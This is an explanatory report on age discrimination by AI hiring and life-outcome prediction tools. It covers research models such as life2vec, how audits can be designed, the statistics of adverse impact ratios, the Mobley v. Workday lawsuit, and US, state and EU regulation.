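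Insurers and employers face a low technical barrier to building such models themselves. Liu and colleagues trained LifeSentence on 52,485 people with a single graphics processor. Many insurers have more customers than that, though their records seldom cover schooling, marriages and past jobs. LifeMem takes 2.63 seconds to update one simulated person with one round of survey answers. At that speed, an employer with 15 years of annual staff surveys could simulate 1,000 employees in about 11 hours. The public code for the 1,000-person agents also lets users create agents from their own data, and an employer that records job interviews already has transcripts.

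But these models may predict individuals poorly. Even with LifeMem, simulated groups were less varied than real ones, and an employer lacks the hospital and tax records that Danish researchers can use.

Withholding a model can still deter some employers, because they would have to pay to build their own. Suppose a career forecast costs £200,000 a year to build and run, and is worth £100 per hire to an employer. It would be worth the money only for employers that hire at least 2,000 people a year. If researchers released a finished model that cost £5,000 a year to run, it would be worth the money for any employer that hires at least 50. Withholding the model would therefore stop employers that hire between 50 and 2,000 people a year, although larger ones would build their own anyway.

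A software vendor can remove much of this protection by spreading the cost across its clients. If 100 employers each hire 200 people a year, the £200,000 comes to £10 per hire. Researchers' restraint therefore matters most before a vendor decides to enter the market.

Researchers can also influence what others consider acceptable. Tina Eliassi-Rad, another life2vec author, told Northeastern University that the tool "shouldn't be used for prediction on real people". The Social Complexity Lab says that insurers should never use it, because insurance works by sharing risk among people who don't know which of them will fall ill. An insurer that built a copy couldn't claim the researchers' support, and a customer or regulator could quote their warning. No study cited here measures whether such warnings change what companies do.

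Withholding individual predictions did not prevent misuse of life2vec's name. The Star's *How long you got?* (2024) reports that fraudulent websites soon offered people a prediction of their life expectancy, often in exchange for personal data. The researchers had released no model that could make such a prediction, but the fraudsters needed only the publicity around life2vec.

Withholding a more accurate model could make things worse for some older applicants if employers build a cruder one that relies more on age. But the more accurate model could harm people in poor health, so releasing it might not help older people overall.

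### What secrecy costs applicants and auditors

Withholding individual predictions protects job applicants only if the developer withholds them from the employer. If an employer can't get a forecast of the health of a bookkeeper applying for a job, it can't use one to reject the bookkeeper. If a vendor gives the employer a score but refuses to show it to the bookkeeper, the employer can still act on it, and the bookkeeper has less chance of challenging it. Companies may call both practices confidentiality.

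Applicants need to see results to discover unfair treatment. An applicant was able to expose iTutorGroup's age limit because changing the date of birth visibly changed the decision. A small deduction for age would often show only in the scores.

Vendors have reasons to limit the number of queries to a model, but those reasons don't explain why an applicant shouldn't see the one score that an employer used. Vendors can object that applicants who could test unlimited versions of a résumé would learn how to manipulate the model, and that competitors might copy it by collecting enough of its scores.

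Researchers' restrictions on access also limit scrutiny. According to the model card for life2vec, its predictions are worse for older people, and its performance differs greatly between people born in Denmark and those born elsewhere. Someone without approved access can't check these results or test how a forecast changes when only the person's age is changed. Savcisens and colleagues say that life2vec needs a fairness audit before anyone uses it to inform public policy, and Liu and colleagues say much the same about LifeSentence. An auditor would need access to the individual predictions that are withheld from the public.

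Group results can't adequately replace individual predictions, because averages can hide the effects of age. Suppose that changing the graduation date from 2015 to 1990 lowers half the applicants' scores by ten points and raises the other half's by ten. The average doesn't change, so an auditor who saw only averages would find no effect of age. With individual scores, the auditor could see that the model penalises age for some kinds of applicant, perhaps those in junior jobs, and rewards it for others.

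### Controlled access for auditors

A secure setting can let auditors see individual scores without releasing them to everyone. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, part of a handbook on protecting statistical data, lists conditions for remote access to confidential records. Only authorised people may use the system, the records stay where they are, someone checks the results before they leave the system, and legal measures back up these rules. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands run such systems for researchers.

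A hiring vendor or an independent body could run one for auditors. The auditor would see each real applicant's score and age, compare people with similar qualifications, and take out only results for groups. The operator could check outgoing files the way Statistics Denmark does. Software there scans every file for personal records, and staff then check any file that the software flags or can't scan, any file larger than one megabyte, and a random 10% of all files.

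Scores for invented applicants can be published with fewer restrictions, because they reveal nothing about a real person. An auditor could submit 200 pairs of résumés that differ in the applicant's age and record each score. If the older version scored lower in 140 pairs, the auditor could publish that figure and describe the kinds of résumé whose scores fell most. The vendor might still want to keep the full list of scores private to make the model harder to copy.

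The auditor's independence would depend on who sets the rules for the audit. If the vendor set them, it could keep an age gap out of the published results by choosing the test cases or by setting a minimum group size larger than the number of applicants over 60. It could also show the auditor a different version of the model from the one employers use. To prevent this, the auditor would need to choose the tests, and the operator would need to keep a record of which version produced each score. If the auditor couldn't safely publish results for a small group of older applicants, it could report them privately to a regulator.

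## Can bias audits and the law stop age-biased hiring tools?

Bias audits and the law can stop some age-biased hiring tools, but not reliably. New York City's audit law doesn't require a test for age, and an audit that puts everyone over 40 in one group can miss bias against the oldest applicants. US courts disagree about whether job applicants may sue over a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages older people. The leading lawsuit, against the software company Workday, began in 2023, and no court has yet found that Workday's software is biased.

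### The four-fifths guideline

If an employer interviews 30 of 100 younger applicants and 21 of 100 older ones, the adverse impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, as evidence of adverse impact.

The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb. An employer can have a lawful reason for a ratio below 0.8, and can lose a lawsuit with a ratio above it. The 1978 guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups but expressly exclude the federal age law, so an auditor who applies the four-fifths figure to age is using it outside the guidelines' scope.

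The ratio can be misleading when numbers are small. If an employer picks three of ten younger applicants and two of ten older ones, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more older applicant would close the gap. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

A high ratio can also hide a large difference in rejections. Suppose a first filter passes 98% of younger applicants and 92% of older ones. The ratio is 0.94, yet the filter rejects older applicants four times as often. Small gaps also multiply when an employer uses several filters in a row. Five filters that each have a ratio of 0.9 give an overall ratio of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, although an auditor who tested each filter separately would pass all five.

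### How age bands hide a penalty

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer that uses a screening tool, with these results.

| Age group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the under-40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 150 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 40 to 54 | 250 | 75 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 55 and over | 150 | 9 | 6% | 0.24 |
| Everyone 40 and over | 400 | 84 | 21% | 0.84 |

An auditor who compares everyone aged 40 and over with everyone younger gets a selection-rate ratio of 0.84, and the tool passes. But the tool selects only nine of the 150 oldest applicants, when it would have selected 37 or 38 at the under-40s' rate. Compared with the most-selected group, which is now the 40-to-54s, the oldest applicants have an even lower ratio, 0.20.

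A test of statistical significance that compares the under-40s with everyone else would also miss the problem, because the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations and courts usually look for at least two or three. The gap for the oldest group is about 5.1 standard deviations.

The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, but US appeals courts disagree about whether a disparate impact claim can rest on harm to only some ages within that group. The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuit appeals courts have required workers who allege disparate impact to compare the whole group with younger workers. The Eighth Circuit worried that employers would otherwise have to balance their results across an almost endless number of age groups.

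The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2017, in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, and let workers over 50 challenge a round of layoffs. It reasoned that the ADEA forbids discrimination because of age and doesn't just protect the over-40s as a group, so an employer can't make up for treating a 58-year-old badly by treating a 42-year-old well. If the table showed whom an employer had kept during layoffs, the oldest workers could take their claim to trial in New Jersey but would probably lose early in New York.

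The Eighth Circuit's worry has some basis in statistics, because someone who tries enough age cut-offs will eventually find a gap by chance. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 40%, though it is lower when the age groups overlap. But an auditor can avoid most of this risk by choosing the age bands before looking at the results and publishing the number of applicants in each. And combining all the over-40s lets an employer offset rejections of people near retirement by hiring people in their early forties.

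### Mobley's claim against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday sells the software but doesn't do the hiring, so the first dispute was whether he could sue it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 and allowed him to rewrite it.

In July 2024 Lin let the disparate impact claims in the amended complaint proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday and made it their agent. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history, recounts that she relied on the number of rejections, on rejection emails that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application, and on the allegation that Workday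 trained its software on biased data. Together these made the claim plausible but don't prove it, since an employer's simple rule about qualifications could also reject someone within an hour at night.

Mobley then asked to invite other older applicants to join the age claim, and Lin agreed on May 16, 2025. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Someone belongs to this group, called a collective, if three things are true:

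1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and gives the match a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could qualify, but Lin left open whether one rated "good" would.

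Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, that employers can switch off its AI features, and that the applicants are too different to share a case. Some who had already joined the case lacked qualifications for some of the jobs, left signs of age out of their applications, or received interviews. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so a notice could reach hundreds of millions of people.

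Lin answered that all the applicants share the central question of whether Workday's AI has a disparate impact on people over 40. On the size of the group, she wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The standard at this stage is low, close to whether the allegations are plausible. The only direct result of the ruling was that eligible people would be told about the case.

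The order also limits what a vendor can be liable for. Lin compared software that only applies an employer's own criteria to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age before refusing to interview those above a cut-off. Workday would not be liable as an agent for providing such a tool. The employer would therefore be responsible for a fixed age limit like iTutorGroup's.

In July 2025 Lin extended the group to include applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. The case then slowed. One week before a January 2026 deadline, the applicants' lawyers asked for six more months, saying Workday had been late to hand over material. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) responded that the lawyers' conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent so many people.

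### Can applicants sue for disparate impact?

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age claim should fail for a more basic reason, that the ADEA doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Everyone agrees that the law forbids employers to reject applicants deliberately because of age. The disagreement is about the provision on practices that are neutral on their face, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities, or otherwise affect that individual's "status as an employee", because of age.

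Two federal appeals courts have read this as protecting only current employees. In the Eleventh Circuit's 2016 case, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had told recruiters to look for people two or three years out of college and to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. It rejected Richard Villarreal, who was 49. In the Seventh Circuit's 2019 case, the medical company CareFusion advertised for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience. It turned down Dale Kleber, who was 58, and hired a 29-year-old.

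Both majorities reasoned that only an employee can have a "status as an employee". They also noted that in 1972 Congress added job applicants to the matching sentence in the law on race and sex but never added them to the ADEA's. In both cases the employer screened applicants by experience, the same kind of proxy that led the age-blind model in the earlier calculation to penalise older people.

The argument for applicants starts from the words "any individual". In a brief supporting Mobley, AARP and AARP Foundation (2026) point out that other parts of the ADEA say only "employee", so "any individual" would be redundant if it meant the same thing. They add that the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that when Congress used the same words in the ADEA and the law on race and sex, it presumably meant the same thing. The Court had read those words broadly in *Griggs*, the diploma case, and in a case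 after *Griggs* it accepted that "employees" can include people who don't currently work for the employer.

Lin sided with the applicants on March 6, 2026, as another judge of the same court had done in 2017. Workday had pointed to failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the ADEA. Those failures are weak evidence that the law excludes them, because some legislators may have voted against a change, or let it lapse, believing the law already covered applicants. Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments (HR Dive, 2026). The EEOC has long held that the ADEA covers applicants, but Workday cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges need not defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Lin replied that the 2017 ruling hadn't depended on deference, and that judges may still find an agency's view persuasive.

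The law's text supports both readings, and neither side's argument about its purpose settles which is right. It would be odd for Congress to protect a 58-year-old from a neutral-looking rule in promotions but not in hiring, where older people have particular trouble. But a court that thinks the wording is clear will leave Congress to change it.

Lin's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal it immediately. Her reason, according to Law360's list of rulings in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, was that a mid-case appeal would not move the lawsuit forward. Until the Supreme Court or Congress decides the question, applicants can't bring this kind of claim under the ADEA in Chicago or Miami, which are in the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, but for now they can in San Francisco.

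Workers who can sue over an age disparity may still lose, because an employer can defend the disparity by showing that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". This is easier to prove than business necessity, which is the standard in race and sex cases. In the 2005 Supreme Court case, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionately larger pay rises to junior police officers, who were mostly younger. The Court accepted the theory of disparate impact, but the older officers lost because matching the pay that nearby forces offered junior officers was a reasonable aim. An employer that screened for recent software skills could make a similar argument.

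### Secret tests and missing ages

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need selection rates by age, but they have had trouble getting the data. In May 2026, they asked for the data from Workday's bias tests of its products, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, explains that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice.

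They suggest that other companies run their bias tests under legal counsel for the same reason. This lets a company look for problems candidly, but it also means that an audit can find an age gap that applicants never hear about. A company that wants to use its test results as a defence would normally have to disclose them, so secrecy helps most when the results are bad. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing warns that a company that looks for bias may find it, but still recommends looking because fixing a problem costs less than a lawsuit.

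Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The contracts let Workday release such data under a court order, but she found that this didn't give it a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some employers had told the applicants to ask Workday for the data. Beeler did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring. But the standard federal report counts staff by job, race and sex, not by age.

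In November 2026 Workday told the court that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data the applicants had obtained contain no ages. The case, which began with one man's claim of age discrimination and now covers thousands of people, may therefore reach its most important hearing without any selection rates for older applicants.

Lin anticipated part of this difficulty in 2025, when she wrote that graduation year or work experience could often stand in for age. Such proxies can help an auditor find an age penalty, but they make it look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool selects 25% of younger applicants and 15% of older ones, a ratio of 0.60, and the groups are the same size.

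| Share of people in the wrong age group | Measured rate, younger | Measured rate, older | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 15% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 24% | 16% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 22% | 18% | 0.82 |

If errors put 30% of people in the wrong group, the tool passes the four-fifths guideline. Older applicants who have deleted their graduation year are even harder to include, and they may be those who most expected discrimination.

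### Workday's motion to break up the group

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to decertify the group, which would leave each of them to sue separately. In a second filing it opposed the applicants' request to represent much larger classes of people who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

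Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that two companies built the three disputed features using different data. It also says that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity.

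These points are stronger now than in 2025, because Lin's preliminary ruling rested on allegations, while at this stage judges examine the evidence. If most of the people who joined can't show that the AI ever scored them, they may not belong to the group as Lin defined it. Differences between the features matter too, because one might disadvantage older people while another doesn't.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their statements would mostly describe rejections whether or not the software was biased. A useful analysis would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers that had turned on the feature with those at employers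 that had not.

The applicants argue that thousands of employers rely on recommendations from the same vendor, so older people compete on unequal terms wherever they apply. In the 2025 order, Lin accepted that variation in a tool's effect between employers would not defeat a claim about its overall effect. But averaging over employers has the same weakness as averaging over ages. The overall result could look fair even if the software favoured older applicants at some firms and penalised them at others.

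Workday denies discriminating. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". A model that ignores age can still have a disparate impact on older applicants, so this statement doesn't rebut such a claim, though Workday's unpublished tests might.

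Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The decision on whether to break up the group will not establish whether the software is biased, but it could determine whether anyone finds out. An expert analysis of a hiring model can cost far more than one rejected bookkeeper could recover, so few of the 15,000 would likely continue alone.

If the federal age claim fails on appeal, a claim under California law may survive. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that the state's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside California, because the company allegedly runs its tools from there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that the complaint's state-law claims include age. Lin also allowed a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave. A court that accepts medical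 leave as a proxy for disability might also accept graduation dates as a proxy for age.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

Private lawsuits matter more now because the federal government has stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against the use of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his lawsuit against Workday and had cited its own guidance on testing hiring algorithms for adverse impact. The EEOC later deleted that guidance, and in September 2025 it told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

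The order doesn't change the ADEA or stop private lawsuits, and Lin certified the Workday group 23 days after Trump signed it. The EEOC can still act against disparate treatment, such as a programmed age limit. But an agency can demand an employer's records before it sues, while an applicant has to sue first. Reuters notes that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know when an employer uses one.

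### State and city rules

New York City has the best-known audit law, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must calculate adverse impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require any test for age, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 55 could show no disparities in its published audit.

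Adding age to the law would help only if the test matched how employers use the scores. For tools that score applicants, the city's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of 400 younger applicants and half of 100 older applicants score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50 people, and 48 of them are younger, it interviews 12% of the younger applicants and 2% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.17.

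Enforcement has been weak as well. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In December 2025, however, the state comptroller criticised the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test.

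Several states have instead applied their general discrimination laws to automated tools. These laws cover age but don't require an audit.

| Place | What the rule does | Covers age in hiring? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Requires a yearly independent audit and a published summary | No | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| California | Applies discrimination law to automated tools, including proxies, and requires employers to keep records for four years | Yes, from 40 | October 2025 |
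| Illinois | Forbids AI use that has a discriminatory effect and requires notice | Yes, from 40 | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Stops employers from using AI as a defence | Yes, through existing law | October 2026 |
| Colorado | Requires notice, explanations and human review | Age bias falls under existing law | Due January 2027 |

Under Seventh Circuit precedent, an applicant in Chicago can't use the ADEA to challenge a tool's disparate impact, but Illinois law forbids employers from using AI in recruitment if it has the effect of discriminating by age. That effect remains difficult to prove because the law doesn't give applicants access to the tool's scores for people of different ages.

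California's rules do not require employers to test their hiring tools for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer did so, how good the test was and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test and to disclose the results, which works against the incentive to keep tests privileged.

Mills calls Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any state. It stops employers from blaming the software, but applicants must still show that discrimination took place, which the Workday applicants have struggled to do.

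Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI, including age discrimination. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the law was due to take effect at the end of June. In May legislators replaced it with a narrower law that relies on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review.

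Connecticut and Colorado also bar most employers from asking for a date of birth or graduation date on a first application. This removes the clearest proxy for age before any software processes the résumé. It also removes the information an auditor would need, unless the employer collects ages separately and keeps them away from recruiters and the scoring model. An employer could collect them with an optional form, as many already do for race and sex, though older applicants who distrust the employer might leave it blank.

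### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places more obligations on companies before anyone complains. It classes as high-risk AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health (but not motor) insurance. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

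Once these rules apply, a vendor will have to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. An employer that uses the system will have to tell applicants about it and assign someone competent to supervise it. An applicant rejected on the basis of its output will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

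The Act doesn't set a maximum age gap or require a public audit like New York's. For most hiring tools, the vendor checks its own compliance. How well this protects older applicants will depend on the age bands the vendor chooses and on whether regulators ask to see the results. EU data protection law puts ethnicity and health, but not age, in a special category of data that companies can rarely process, so a vendor can more easily collect birth dates to test for bias.

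The same duty will have different effects in hiring and in insurance, because the EU's ban on age discrimination covers only employment. A hiring vendor that finds its tool unjustifiably penalizes 58-year-olds or 25-year-olds has found a legal problem. A life insurer will have to assess how its system affects people's fundamental rights before using it, but may still price by age where national law allows.
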